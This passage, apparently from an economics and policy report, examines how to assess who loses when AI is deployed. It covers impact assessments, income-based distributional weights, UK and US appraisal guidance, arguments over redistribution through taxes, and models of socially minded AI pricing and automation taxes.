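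In Canada, federal departments that want to automate administrative decisions must already complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers produce a score, which determines the system's impact level. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must publish the results before the system goes into production, meet the requirements for that level, and update the assessment if the system's functions or scope change. Publication lets outsiders challenge a department's answers, whereas notifying an authority, as the EU requires, does not guarantee that they can. But the score is itself an aggregate that combines the system's effect on people with its design, data and type of decision.

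Microsoft's product teams use the company's impact assessment template, published in 2022, to list the people a system could affect, including people who do not use it, and the potential benefits and harms for each. A team would list the ten people who lose out separately if it thought of them, but the template does not specify how large a loss would stop a release.

| Assessment | Who carries it out | Legal status in December 2026 | Does a group's loss decide the outcome? |
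|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, and some users of AI in credit and insurance | Duty begins on 2 December 2027 | No |
| Canada, Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | Compulsory | Not by itself; the score sets the requirements |
| Microsoft's template | Microsoft's product teams | Company policy, not law | No |

### Collecting sensitive data to find a loss

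To compare results by ethnicity, religion or health, an evaluator needs this information about the people in the test, but European data protection law restricts its use. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, which originally covered only developers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the exception to developers of other AI systems and models, and to organisations that deploy AI. The exception does not require them to check for bias.

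The organisation must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and it may not share them with anyone else. These rules protect the people the data describe, but the ban on sharing could make it harder for outsiders to check a company's results. Barocas and colleagues point out that outside evaluations may be more credible, because a developer may not want to publish an embarrassing finding.

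Many breakdowns that help identify concentrated losses do not need this exception. Income, age and occupation are not specially protected categories, although ordinary privacy rules still apply to them. A lack of expertise may be a more common obstacle. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many organisations that develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to people's rights systematically. Permission to collect more data will not help these organisations much until they know which groups and outcomes to compare.

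## Weighting gains by who receives them

A breakdown of version A of the 1,000-person case would show that ten people lose $8,000 each and that they earn a third of what the winners earn. The evaluator would still have to decide how much those losses count against the winners' total gain of $99,000. To do this, the evaluator can give each person a distributional weight, a number that economists usually calculate from the person's income.

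### From the value of a dollar to a weight

An extra $100 matters more to someone who earns $20,000 than to someone who earns $60,000. Economists call this the diminishing marginal utility of income, where marginal utility is the well-being that one more dollar adds. The usual formula for well-being at income y is

u(y) = y^(1−η) / (1 − η), or u(y) = ln y when η = 1.

Marginal utility is the slope of this curve, y^(−η). The number η, *inequality aversion*, sets how fast the slope falls as income rises. Dividing a person's marginal utility by that of someone on a reference income r gives the weight:

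w = y^(−η) / r^(−η) = (r / y)^η.

With r at $60,000, a dollar to someone on $20,000 has a weight of 3 if η is 1, about 4.2 if η is 1.3, and 9 if η is 2. If η is 0, every weight is 1 and the total is an unweighted sum of dollars. The choice of r changes the size of a weighted total but not its sign. For example, when η is 1, lowering r to $20,000 would make every weight and the total a third as large.

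The economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money in a leaky bucket, and this comparison helps in judging whether a value of η is reasonable. If η is 1, transferring money from a person on $60,000 to a person on $20,000 is worthwhile as long as less than two thirds of it is lost on the way. If η is 2, the transfer is worthwhile as long as less than eight ninths is lost. Anyone who finds that loss excessive would choose a lower η.

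In Fan and Nguyen's total, an hour saved counts for more where wages are higher. If income rises in proportion to wages, a weight with η = 1 cancels this difference, so an hour counts the same wherever someone saves it. The same weight would cancel the rich neighbourhood's advantage in Manski's policing example if willingness to pay rose in proportion to income.

Economists estimate η from surveys of life satisfaction, from how people save and insure themselves, and from how steeply taxes rise with income. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.3 (Layard and colleagues, 2008) and 1.5 (Groom and Maddison, 2018). *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, puts the plausible range for the United Kingdom at 1 to 1.5 and recommends 1.25. These methods do not all measure the same thing, because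 a person's caution with their own money need not match their view of inequality between other people. A narrow range of estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

### Utilitarian, Atkinson and prioritarian functions

The same weight can rest on different moral views, and each corresponds to a different social welfare function.

A utilitarian adds up well-being. Besides his thought experiment, Harsanyi gave a formal argument for this in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences and the evaluator's satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and that the evaluator is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone affected is. He proved that the evaluator must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with equal weights if the evaluator is also impartial. For a utilitarian, a dollar counts for more when it goes to a poor person only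 because it produces more well-being, and η is a factual estimate of how much more.

Anthony Atkinson used the same formula in *On the Measurement of Inequality* (1970), but he treated η as a judgement about how much inequality matters. His measure is the *equally distributed equivalent income*, the income that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it:

y* = [(1/n) Σ yᵢ^(1−η)]^(1/(1−η)).

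When η is 1, y* is the geometric mean of incomes. In version A, average income rises from $59,600 to $59,619, while y* falls from about $59,344 to $59,139. Under Atkinson's function, the outcome is therefore a loss of about $205 per person instead of a gain of $19. Atkinson's index of inequality, which is the gap between y* and average income as a share of the average, rises from 0.43% to 0.80%.

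A *prioritarian* thinks that a gain in well-being itself matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. The legal scholar Matthew Adler defends this view at length in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012). The function is

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ),

where g rises more and more slowly as well-being increases. Take g to be the square root, and suppose a policy can either raise one person from 80 units of well-being to 90 or raise another from 20 to 29. A utilitarian prefers the ten units to the nine. For the prioritarian, the larger gain is worth √90 − √80 ≈ 0.54 and the smaller one √29 − √20 ≈ 0.91, so the worse-off person comes first.

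A prioritarian weights a dollar in proportion to g′(u) × u′(y), where g′(u) is how much an extra unit of well-being matters at the person's current level and u′(y) is how much well-being an extra dollar buys. Income data alone cannot separate the two factors. A formula based only on income would leave out the extra weight a prioritarian would give to someone who has a decent income but is badly off for another reason, such as a chronic illness.

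Harsanyi's theorem is also the source of the main objection to prioritarianism. Suppose only one person is affected, and she can have 49 units of well-being for certain or an even chance of 100 or zero. The gamble gives her higher expected well-being, at 50. A prioritarian who takes the expected value of √u would choose the certain 49, because √49 is 7 and the average of √u in the gamble is only 5. The evaluator would overrule her about a risk that affects nobody else. Some prioritarians accept this. Others apply g to each person's expected well-being instead, which avoids the problem but ignores how unequal the actual outcome is.

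### The verdict on the 1,000-person case

With logarithmic utility, the change in total well-being in version A is

990 × ln(60,100 / 60,000) + 10 × ln(12,000 / 20,000) = 1.65 − 5.11 = −3.46.

In version B it is

990 × ln(60,100 / 60,000) + 10 × ln(52,000 / 60,000) = 1.65 − 1.43 = +0.22.

Version A, which had a surplus of $19,000, is now clearly a loss. Version B still passes.

Economists disagree about η, but Version A fails and Version B passes at every value in Freeman and Groom's range. Version A fails when η exceeds about 0.16, far below that range, and Version B fails only when η exceeds about 2.9, nearly twice the top of it. The result depends much more on the losers' income. With logarithmic utility and an $8,000 loss, the deployment would pass if the ten losers had started with $53,000 each and fail if they had started with $52,000.

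Income weights work well for detecting losses to poor people but poorly for detecting large losses to middle-income people. Version B would fail on an unweighted total only if each loser lost more than $9,900, and logarithmic utility lowers that limit only to about $9,120.

Income weights give well-paid losers less protection than an unweighted total does. If the ten losers earned $120,000, each dollar they lost would have a weight of one half when η is 1, and the total would rise from +$19,000 to about +$59,000. Workers in cognitive occupations are generally better paid than others, so in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario a weighted total would count much of their lost pay at less than its dollar value and other workers' gains at more. That may well be the right judgement about inequality, but an evaluator who adopted income weights to protect people whose careers AI destroys could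 approve more of those losses.

There is a serious argument that version B *should* pass. Suppose nobody knew in advance who the ten losers would be. Each of the 1,000 people would face a 99% chance of gaining $100 and a 1% chance of losing $8,000. Anyone whose η is below about 2.9 would accept that gamble, since the welfare sum for version B is the expected utility of the gamble multiplied by 1,000. Blocking the deployment would then deny everyone a risk they wanted to take. The argument is much less persuasive if the ten are translators, because their chance of losing was never 1% and the other 990 people faced no risk.

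### Why a fixed weight understates an $8,000 loss

In practice, analysts rarely calculate utilities. They multiply each person's gain or loss by a weight based on that person's starting income. For version A with η = 1, this gives

$99,000 − 3 × $80,000 = −$141,000.

Using a fixed weight works for small changes, because the weight hardly varies when income moves by $100, but it does not work for a loss of 40% of income. The weight is 3 for the first dollar lost, when the person has $20,000, and 5 for the last, when the person is down to $12,000. It averages about 3.8 over the whole loss, so each loser's $8,000 counts as about $30,650 rather than the $24,000 that the fixed weight gives.

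A better approximation for a loss L from income y is

weighted loss ≈ w × L × (1 + ηL / 2y).

The term ηL/2y is the error in the fixed weight. The corresponding correction is less than 0.1% for a winner who gains $100 and 20% for the losers in version A. The true error for those losers is 28%, because even the better approximation underestimates the error when the loss is this large.

The table gives both calculations, with every total expressed in dollars to someone who earns $60,000.

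| η | Version A, fixed weights | Version A, full calculation | Version B, fixed weights | Version B, full calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$19,000 | +$19,000 | +$19,000 | +$19,000 |
| 1 | −$141,000 | −$207,600 | +$19,000 | +$13,100 |
| 1.3 | −$234,700 | −$361,600 | +$19,000 | +$11,200 |
| 2 | −$621,000 | −$1,101,200 | +$19,000 | +$6,500 |
| 3 | −$2,061,000 | −$4,701,200 | +$19,000 | −$700 |

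With fixed weights, version B has the same total whatever the value of η. Fixed weights also give the same total, −$141,000 when η is 1, for version A and for the case in which 800 poor people lose $100 each. The full calculation gives −$207,600 for version A but about −$142,000 for the other case, because a $100 loss barely changes anyone's weight. Fixed weights therefore leave out the only part of the welfare function that responds to how concentrated a loss is.

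One problem with the full calculation is that it treats a year's income as all that a person has to live on. Someone with savings or access to credit could spread an $8,000 loss over ten years, losing $800 a year. The loss would then count as about $24,500, close to what the fixed weight gives, though version A would still fail. Another problem is that when η is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as income approaches zero, so the loss to one freelancer whose income fell to nothing would outweigh any gain to any number of people. Analysts can avoid this absurd result by using consumption instead of income, because savings, family and public benefits usually keep consumption above zero.

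### Britain's weights

The British government's manual for appraising public spending and regulation, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), includes a weight of this kind:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3.

Analysts must first *equivalise* the incomes, adjusting them for the size and make-up of each household, and must present the weighted estimate beside the unweighted one. For version A, a minister would see +$19,000 next to about −$235,000 and would know that the decision depended on whose dollars were given more weight.

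Weighting is not routine. HM Treasury wants distributional analysis to be proportionate to the effects, and allows a description in words where these are small. Where redistribution is an objective or the distributional effects are highly significant, analysts should estimate how each group's welfare changes. MHCLG, the housing ministry, considers weights most relevant to policies that benefit people on low incomes relatively more. That makes sense for housing subsidies, but a department that used weights only for such policies would not apply them to deployments like version A, where they turn a gain into a loss.

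Freeman and Groom would make weighting compulsory whenever a proposal's effects are materially unequal. They also found a weakness in using one weight for a whole group. In a simulation of British incomes, the Green Book's formula gives the poorest fifth of the population a weight of 2.72, but when they averaged the weights of the individuals in that fifth, they got 4.08. Part of the difference arises because they compared incomes with the national mean instead of the median; using the median would give about 3.2. The rest arises because the formula bases the group's weight on its median member, who is better off than its poorest members, whose individual weights are very high. Freeman and Groom recommend using individual weights when the analyst knows who gains and loses.

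For projects big enough to change the economy, they want a full welfare analysis instead of standard rates. The same reasoning applies to a person who loses 40% of their income, however small the project is.

The Treasury has since acted on part of the review. It cut its main *discount rate*, the rate used to reduce the value of future benefits, from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026). The update log for HM Treasury's *The Green Book*, first published in 2013, lists the revision of 28 October 2026 as a change to discounting, with no mention of the weights.

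### America's weights, and their withdrawal

In 2023, the United States revised Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. The revision allowed agencies to weight benefits and costs by income, with an exponent of 1.4. The United States dropped these weights about fifteen months later. For version A, fixed weights with this exponent would give about −$273,000.

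OMB issued the revision on 9 November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. In that version, OMB asks agencies to describe separately how benefits and costs fall on different groups, but it doesn't provide official weights for them.

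The weights had met resistance before the change of administration. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that most of the experts the government asked to review the draft thought its changes to distributional analysis were ill-advised. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) examines the modelling and data problems the new options raised. An agency needs to know the incomes of everyone who gains or loses, including people who pay indirectly through higher prices or lower wages.

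*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* makes a sharper criticism, arguing that the weights could make protecting property very inefficient. With an exponent of 1.4, a flood barrier that saves $100,000 of property for households on half the median income would count for as much as one that saves almost $700,000 for households on twice the median. A government could therefore protect far less property for the same money and still record a higher benefit.

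The article also warns of unequal protection from deadly risks. Richer people will pay more for safety, but perhaps not by enough to offset the lower weight on their money. Suppose that willingness to pay for safety rises with income to the power of 0.6. For someone on twice the median income, the weighted value of avoiding a given risk of death would be

2^0.6 × 2^(−1.4) ≈ 0.57,

or 57% of the value for someone on the median. Agencies can avoid this by valuing everyone's safety equally. But then they are no longer applying the weights to what people would actually pay, and they need a separate justification for treating lives and property differently.

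The think tank Equitable Growth takes the opposite side in its working paper *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, which argues that weighting is feasible for many federal agencies and is a way to overcome a bias against people with lower incomes. In the flood barrier example, an agency that didn't use weights would protect expensive houses first, and the people in cheaper ones would be the least able to rebuild.

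### Should taxes do the redistributing?

Proponents of the most influential objection to weights agree that distribution matters. In *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design* (1979), Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser argued that governments should choose projects by total benefits and pursue equality through the tax system. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell extended the argument to legal rules in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994).

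Any rule that takes more from people as they earn more weakens the incentive to earn, just as an income tax does. If the rule redistributes by distorting some other activity, that distortion is an additional loss. Suppose the government replaced the rule with the efficient one and adjusted income tax so that people at each income level ended up, on average, where the old rule had left them. The incentive to earn would be unchanged, and the money the old rule wasted could be used to make everybody better off.

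In Version A, for example, blocking the deployment saves the losers $80,000 and costs the winners $99,000, or about $1.24 for every dollar saved. If the government could deliver a dollar to the losers for less than that, both sides would prefer the deployment with compensation. At the 19 cents of waste per dollar that Korinek and colleagues considered, full compensation would cost $95,200 and leave $3,800 to share. An evaluator who used weights and then blocked the deployment would have protected the losers at a higher cost than necessary.

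Nathaniel Hendren built the cost of taxation into the weights themselves, in *Efficient Welfare Weights* (2020). When a government cuts taxes by a dollar for people at some income level, the cut rarely costs it exactly a dollar, because people change how much they earn. Suppose a dollar for high earners costs only 70 cents, since they earn more and pay tax on it, while a dollar for low earners costs $1.10, since some people earn less in order to qualify. The government could then turn a dollar of benefit to low earners into

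$1.10 / $0.70 ≈ $1.57

of benefit to high earners. A project that gives the low earners a dollar is therefore worth as much as one that gives the high earners $1.57. The weight comes from the cost of moving money, and it requires no view about how much inequality matters.

Hendren estimates that in the United States a dollar to the poor is worth roughly one and a half to two times a dollar to the rich. An η of 1.3 produces much larger differences. Version A fails if the losers' weight is more than 1.24 times the winners'. Since $20,000 and $60,000 are not the extremes of American incomes, the result with Hendren's weights would probably be close.

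Benjamin Lockwood and Matthew Weinzierl (2016) assumed that American tax policy was the best available given what policymakers wanted and believed, then worked out what those wants and beliefs must have been. The policies since 1979 implied either less concern for redistribution than economists usually assume or a more pessimistic view of how much taxes discourage earning. This is an interesting way to hold a government to its own standards, but a doubtful guide to what the weights *should* be, because a tax code also reflects lobbying, old compromises and mistakes.

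### When the transfer does not arrive

Hylland and Zeckhauser's argument depends on the tax adjustment happening, and even a perfect adjustment of income tax would fail to compensate for most concentrated losses. Suppose that another 200 people in version A earn $20,000 and that the deployment does not affect them. The government can see that people at this income have lost a total of $80,000, or an average of $381 each, so it cuts their taxes by that amount. The cut covers the group's total loss, but the 200 people who lost nothing each gain $381, and the ten losers are each still $7,619 short. To compensate the ten fully through a tax cut for everyone earning $20,000, the government would have to spend $1.68 million.

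Defenders of the tax approach can answer that gains and losses even out over many decisions, so someone who loses from one efficient project will probably gain from others. This argument is reasonable for roads and electricity prices, but much less convincing for a person whose occupation disappears, because no plausible series of $100 gains would replace the lost income. Losses may also keep falling on the same people. A translator who loses clients to one model is likely to lose more to the next.

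Borders are another obstacle. If an American company releases a model, a translator in Kenya may lose her income, and no tax authority collects money from American users to compensate her. Ordinary appraisal would not record her loss either, since the Green Book generally counts only UK residents. If the company applied weights worldwide, small losses in poor countries would dominate the total. With η at 1.3, each dollar lost by a translator earning $3,000 a year would count as much as about $49 lost by someone earning $60,000. Small gains in poor countries would dominate too, which might be a good reason to offer those countries lower prices.

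Compensation through taxes can also come too late. A legislature may take years to change taxes, while a company can release a model to millions of users in a day. Someone who cannot pay the rent in the meantime may suffer damage that a later transfer does not undo. The legislature may also never act, in which case the defence of the deployment again depends on what the winners *could* have paid.

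Supporters of Kaplow and Shavell's view can reasonably reply that if elected representatives have decided against more redistribution, an agency that uses weights is overriding them, and an AI company has even less authority to do so. But a legislature that has not acted has not necessarily decided against redistribution, and publishing weighted and unweighted totals together, as the Green Book requires, does not override anyone's decision.

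The weakness of the tax system only partly supports using income weights. Weights can take account of people in other countries, and an evaluator can apply them before a release instead of years afterwards. But if ten people lose out in a group of 210 who all have the same income, neither income weights nor an income tax can single out those ten. Helping them requires identifying them and then either compensating them directly or limiting what they can lose.

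## A model of how a socially minded AI firm would price

The price an AI company charges can also affect how much people lose. A high price slows the replacement of workers, but it keeps the technology from people who would benefit from it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) works out what a company should charge if it cares about workers and the public as well as profit. It concludes that a company with little competition should usually charge less than the most profitable price, even when its product replaces low-paid workers.

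The paper discloses that Pascual Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025), Anton Korinek, another of the council's ten members, describes his role as guiding research and giving feedback on Anthropic's economic impact assessments. The paper argues against taxing AI, which suits AI companies, but it also argues that they should give up much of their profit margin.

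### From Lerner's rule to a social price

The starting point is Lerner's rule, which gives the most profitable price for a company without close competitors:

(P − MC) / P = 1/ε.

P is the price, and MC is the *marginal cost*, the cost of supplying one more unit. The elasticity ε is the percentage of sales the company loses when it raises its price by 1%. If a unit costs $15 to supply and ε is 4, the company should charge $20, because the $5 margin is a quarter of the price.

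Lehr and Restrepo's modified rule is

(P − MC) / P = M/ε,

where M combines the company's motives. If M is 1, the company charges the profit-maximising $20. If M is 0.5, it charges about $17.14, and if M is 0, it charges its cost of $15. If M is 1.2, it charges about $21.43, which is more than a company interested only in profit would charge.

For an AI that can do the work of one occupation, M has four parts:

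M = 1 − μ + μG(n/q) + λD(n/q).

Here q is the amount of work that AI does in the occupation and n is the amount that people still do.

The 1 represents the profit motive and the −μ represents the efficiency motive. The efficiency motive lowers the price because, at any price above cost, some customers go without a product that is worth more to them than it costs to supply. Lehr and Restrepo set μ to 0.5, so the company would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy.

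G, the distributional motive, measures how much more a dollar counts when it goes to the occupation's workers than to the average person. It is positive for workers from poorer households, which raises the price, and negative for workers from richer ones, which lowers it.

The last part is the motive to avoid disrupting the labour market. D measures a pay cut as a share of the household's earnings, so the same dollar cut counts for more in a low-paid household. Unlike G, D is always positive, because the company wants to avoid disrupting well-paid workers too. D also ignores what those workers gain from cheaper goods. Lehr and Restrepo set λ so that the company would give up $1 of profit to raise the average displaced worker's wages by $2.

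Both terms for workers include n/q, so they shrink as AI does more of the work. When AI supplies four times as much as people do, a price cut applies to four times as much work as the pay cut that comes with it.

### Prices for 525 occupations

Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 American occupations, using census survey data from 2017 to 2021. For each occupation, they imagined an AI that could do the work at half the cost of a human worker. They chose half because, at a standard markup, this would raise output per worker 2.4-fold, which is at the upper end of existing estimates. In the model, workers leave each occupation at a rate of 4% a year.

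The AI's output is indistinguishable from a person's, so both sell at the same price, and workers' pay falls to the price of the AI. If the AI costs the company 50% of the old wage and the company adds a 32% markup, pay falls to 0.5 × 1.32 = 66% of its old level. The pay column below uses this calculation. Markups here are percentages of cost, whereas Lerner's rule expresses them as percentages of price.

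| What the company cares about | Initial markup | Workers' pay, compared with before AI | Long-run markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | About 32% | 66% | 50% |
| Profit and efficiency (utilitarian) | About 15% | 58% | 20% |
| The same, with income weights | 15% for low-paid jobs, 14% for high-paid | 58% and 57% | 20% |
| Profit and labour-market stability | Above 32%, and highest for low-paid jobs | Above 66% | 50% |
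| All four motives | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid | 67% and 58% | 20% |

The profit maximiser starts at 32% rather than 50% because it has to compete with the occupation's workers. As they leave, it becomes the only supplier and can charge more. The company with all four motives moves in the opposite direction in low-paid jobs, from 33% to 20%, because fewer and fewer workers are left to protect.

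The paper's long run is a century. If the work people do in an occupation declines by 4% a year, half of the original amount remains after 17 years, so a cashier aged 50 could retire before the adjustment was half complete.

The choice of price matters much less to workers than the arrival of the AI. Someone who earned $40,000 would earn about $26,400 if the company maximised profit and $23,000 if it were utilitarian. The difference is $3,400, but the worker loses at least $13,600 in both cases. Lehr and Restrepo assume that the AI is productive enough to be worth releasing, so they compare ways of selling it and do not test whether the company should hold it back.

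### Why income weights barely change the price

Adding income weights raises the utilitarian company's markup by only 0.1 percentage points for the lowest-paid jobs. One reason is that people in low-paid jobs do not all live in poor households. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid 5% of occupations, but their households range from the bottom of the income distribution to the 70th percentile, with an average at the 42nd. A higher price for an AI cashier would protect a wealthy family's teenager as well as a single parent. Many of the poorest households also have no earnings, so protecting wages does not help them.

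High-paid jobs are more segregated by income than low-paid ones. The average economist, for example, comes from a household at the 90th percentile of income. Moving a dollar to workers in the highest-paid jobs carries a distributional penalty of 12 cents, while moving one to workers in the lowest-paid jobs brings a gain of only one cent. These patterns also hold for the jobs most exposed to language models, which are spread across the income distribution.

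Another reason is that the weights are nearly flat across incomes. Lehr and Restrepo used the ones that Lockwood and Weinzierl inferred from American tax policy. The company would give up $1 of profit to raise incomes by $1.90 at the bottom of the income distribution or by $3 at the top. If the average person's weight is 1, the poorest have a weight of about 1.05 and the richest about 0.67.

As a test, Lehr and Restrepo made the company's distributional concerns ten times as strong. The markup for the lowest-paid jobs was then only one percentage point above the utilitarian level. For the highest-paid jobs, it fell to half the utilitarian level, and AI output rose by 20%.

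This test is less demanding than it sounds. Multiplying each weight's distance from 1 by ten raises the weight of the poorest to only about 1.5 and lowers that of the richest to −2.3. A negative weight means the company would pay to make rich people poorer, which few supporters of redistribution want. The British government's formula gives someone on a third of the median income a weight of about 4.2 and never produces a negative weight.

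The model's equations show how large a weight would have to be to change the conclusion. At the profit-maximising price, AI does about 2.5 times as much of the work as people do, so workers earn about $40 for every $100 of AI sales. Raising the price by 1% would give them another 40 cents. It would also drive away customers who valued the service at more than its cost, destroying about $1 of value. The increase is worthwhile only if each dollar to the workers counts for at least

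1 + 1/0.4 = 3.5

times as much as a dollar to the average person. Below that weight, a company that cares about welfare should charge less than the profit maximiser.

In the 1,000-person case, if the British exponent of 1.3 applied and the average person earned $60,000, the losers in version A would pass this threshold but those in version B would not. The paper's finding that income weights hardly matter is therefore well supported for cashiers as a group and for the American tax system's weights, but it would not hold for an occupation with workers nearly all from poor households.

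### Households that lose everything and households that lose nothing

Lehr and Restrepo treat everyone in an income percentile as one household. If cashier work provides 2% of a percentile's earnings and cashiers' pay falls by 34%, the percentile loses 0.7% of its earnings. But a household in that percentile that lives on one cashier's wage loses 34%, and most others lose nothing.

More detailed data would not solve this problem, because the company's distributional motive is linear. Each extra dollar a household spends on the general good, which stands for most consumption, raises its well-being by the same amount. A loss of $13,600 to one household therefore counts the same as a loss of $1 to each of 13,600 households at the same income level. Version A understates an $8,000 loss because it uses these fixed weights.

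The disruption motive looks more promising because it measures losses against a household's own earnings. But it also weights those losses in proportion to their size, so one household that loses everything counts the same as 100 similar households that each lose 1%.

The model also has no unemployment. Every worker who stays in the occupation takes the same pay cut, whereas a real employer might keep two thirds of its staff at full pay and dismiss the rest. Under the linear formula, the two outcomes would count as equally bad.

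Letting the value of a dollar rise as a person gets poorer would change the result less than one might expect. If a worker's pay fell from $60,000 to 66% of that level, the British exponent would raise their weight from 1 to about 1.7, about half of the 3.5 needed. A large loss can therefore leave the price unchanged even when the model accounts for its size, because so many customers benefit from the lower price.

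Lehr and Restrepo repeated the exercise for a more capable AI that costs 20% as much as a worker. Their equations imply that workers' pay would fall by about 70% even at the profit-maximising price. Yet the company's concern for workers affects the price less than before, because AI output is more than ten times as large and the benefits to customers grow with it. They conclude that a company with a sufficiently productive AI should balance only access and profit, which would mean giving workers the least weight when each of them had the most to lose.

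Modeling the automation of one occupation at a time also makes workers' losses look easier to escape. A cashier can move into customer service if customer service is hiring, but the same language model may replace both jobs. Lehr and Restrepo's general formula allows for effects across occupations, but they set these to zero in the exercise. A company selling access to one general-purpose model would also find it hard to charge 33% above cost when the model replaces a cashier and 15% when it replaces an economist.

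### A planner and competing companies

Lehr and Restrepo compare the company with a social planner who has the same concern for welfare and stability but no special interest in profit. The planner's initial markup would be 7% for the lowest-paid jobs and less than 1% for the highest-paid, compared with 33% and 15% for the company with all four motives. Over time the planner's markup would fall to zero. Most of the company's markup therefore comes from its interest in profit.

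The 7% figure may not follow from the paper's stated weights. The paper gives the planner equal weights on welfare and stability, but the two published markups for low-paid jobs, 33% and 7%, seem to fit the planner's equation only if stability has half the weight of welfare. With equal weights, the same equation implies that the planner would at first keep the AI out of the lowest-paid jobs altogether, though by a narrow margin. The case for low prices is therefore more sensitive to λ, the weight on disruption, than to the income weights that the paper tests.

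The argument for low prices is stronger in two cases. If taxes and transfers already cushion workers' losses, the company has less reason to do so itself, provided the help reaches the people who lose. If an AI makes something that people could never make, such as a new protein, it displaces nobody, and both terms for workers drop out of the model.

Competition weakens the argument. Lehr and Restrepo show that when several identical companies sell the same AI, the profit and efficiency part of M, 1 − μ, is divided by the number of companies, while the terms for workers stay the same. Four companies that care only about profit would initially charge a markup of about 8%, less than a utilitarian monopolist would. Customers would already have nearly all the access that is worth its cost, so protecting workers would become a socially minded company's main reason to depart from the market price.

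Such a company therefore has more reason to raise its price but can do less good by raising it. The extension assumes that all competitors have the same motives. If only one of them limited its sales, the others could sell more, and workers would lose much of the protection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell rival models, so the results with competition probably describe today's market better than the monopoly results do.

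### Should governments tax automation?

Much of the earlier research favours taxing technology that increases inequality, at least when governments have few other ways to redistribute. Lehr and Restrepo trace the disagreement to the earlier models' starting point, an efficient economy in which AI sells at cost. A small tax there first drives away customers who barely wanted the product, so little value is lost. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a 1% price rise from that starting point would destroy about 2 cents of value and give workers about 14 cents for every $100 of AI sales. The rise would be worthwhile if a dollar to the workers counted for just 12% more than a dollar to the average person.

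Under a monopoly, the same rise would destroy about $1, because the price is already too high and every lost customer valued the service well above its cost. The monopolist's markup works like a tax that has already slowed automation, except that the company keeps the revenue. A government could use the revenue from a real tax to compensate the workers, but the exercise leaves this out because its planner can control only the supply of AI.

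Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, defend a tax on grounds that have nothing to do with inequality. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them reduces the income that people spend on its own products and its rivals'. Suppose a worker costs $100 and an AI costs $30. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay, and workers spend half of their income in the industry. Each replacement saves the firm $70 and costs the industry

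0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35

in sales. With ten equal firms, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of this. It will keep replacing workers until the cost of fitting AI into the next task reaches $66.50, whereas the firms would make the most profit together if they all stopped at $35. No firm gains by stopping early, even if it foresees the result, and a tax of $31.50 per task would correct the incentive. They argue that a universal basic income or a tax on profits would not, because neither changes what the firm saves by automating one more task.

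The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they address different problems that could exist at once. Lehr and Restrepo worry about too little competition among the companies that sell AI, while Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas worry about competition among the firms that buy it. If the $30 price already included a 32% markup, the markup would be about $7, less than a quarter of the tax the example calls for.

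The case for this tax depends on how much spending the industry loses. In their main model, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry, though they report that the problem remains when they relax this assumption. Total American employment has kept growing since 2022, so the collapse in demand they warn about has not appeared so far. An article on interest.co.nz adds that slowing adoption could backfire on a country's own workers, because many of its firms compete with AI adopters abroad.

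Other arguments for a tax address concentrated losses more directly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, who found that firms automate too much when displaced workers cannot borrow while they look for new work. Lehr and Restrepo's linear measure of well-being leaves out the harm of having to cut spending suddenly, so their result does not refute this argument.

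### When a higher price harms workers twice

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) describe conditions in which a higher AI price harms the workers who compete with AI, whereas Lehr and Restrepo assume that it always helps them. In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, a country imports AI from a foreign monopolist, and each firm in one sector either adopts it completely or not at all. A firm that adopts it no longer needs unskilled workers, who move to the rest of the economy and push down unskilled wages there.

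Suppose the work costs a firm $100 per unit with people and $60 with AI. If the supplier raises its fee so that the cost with AI becomes $90, the firm still uses AI and no worker gets their job back. But the firm's products become more expensive, and the higher fees leave the country. If prices rise 5%, a displaced worker whose pay has already fallen from $100 to $80 a day can buy only what about $76 bought before. Workers lose when cheap AI arrives and again when its price rises, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm."

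The second loss is not inevitable. If the sectors that take in displaced workers need skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, a higher fee can push skilled workers into those sectors and raise the demand for unskilled ones. If the AI company's owners live in the same country, its profits also stay there, though little of that money may reach the displaced workers.

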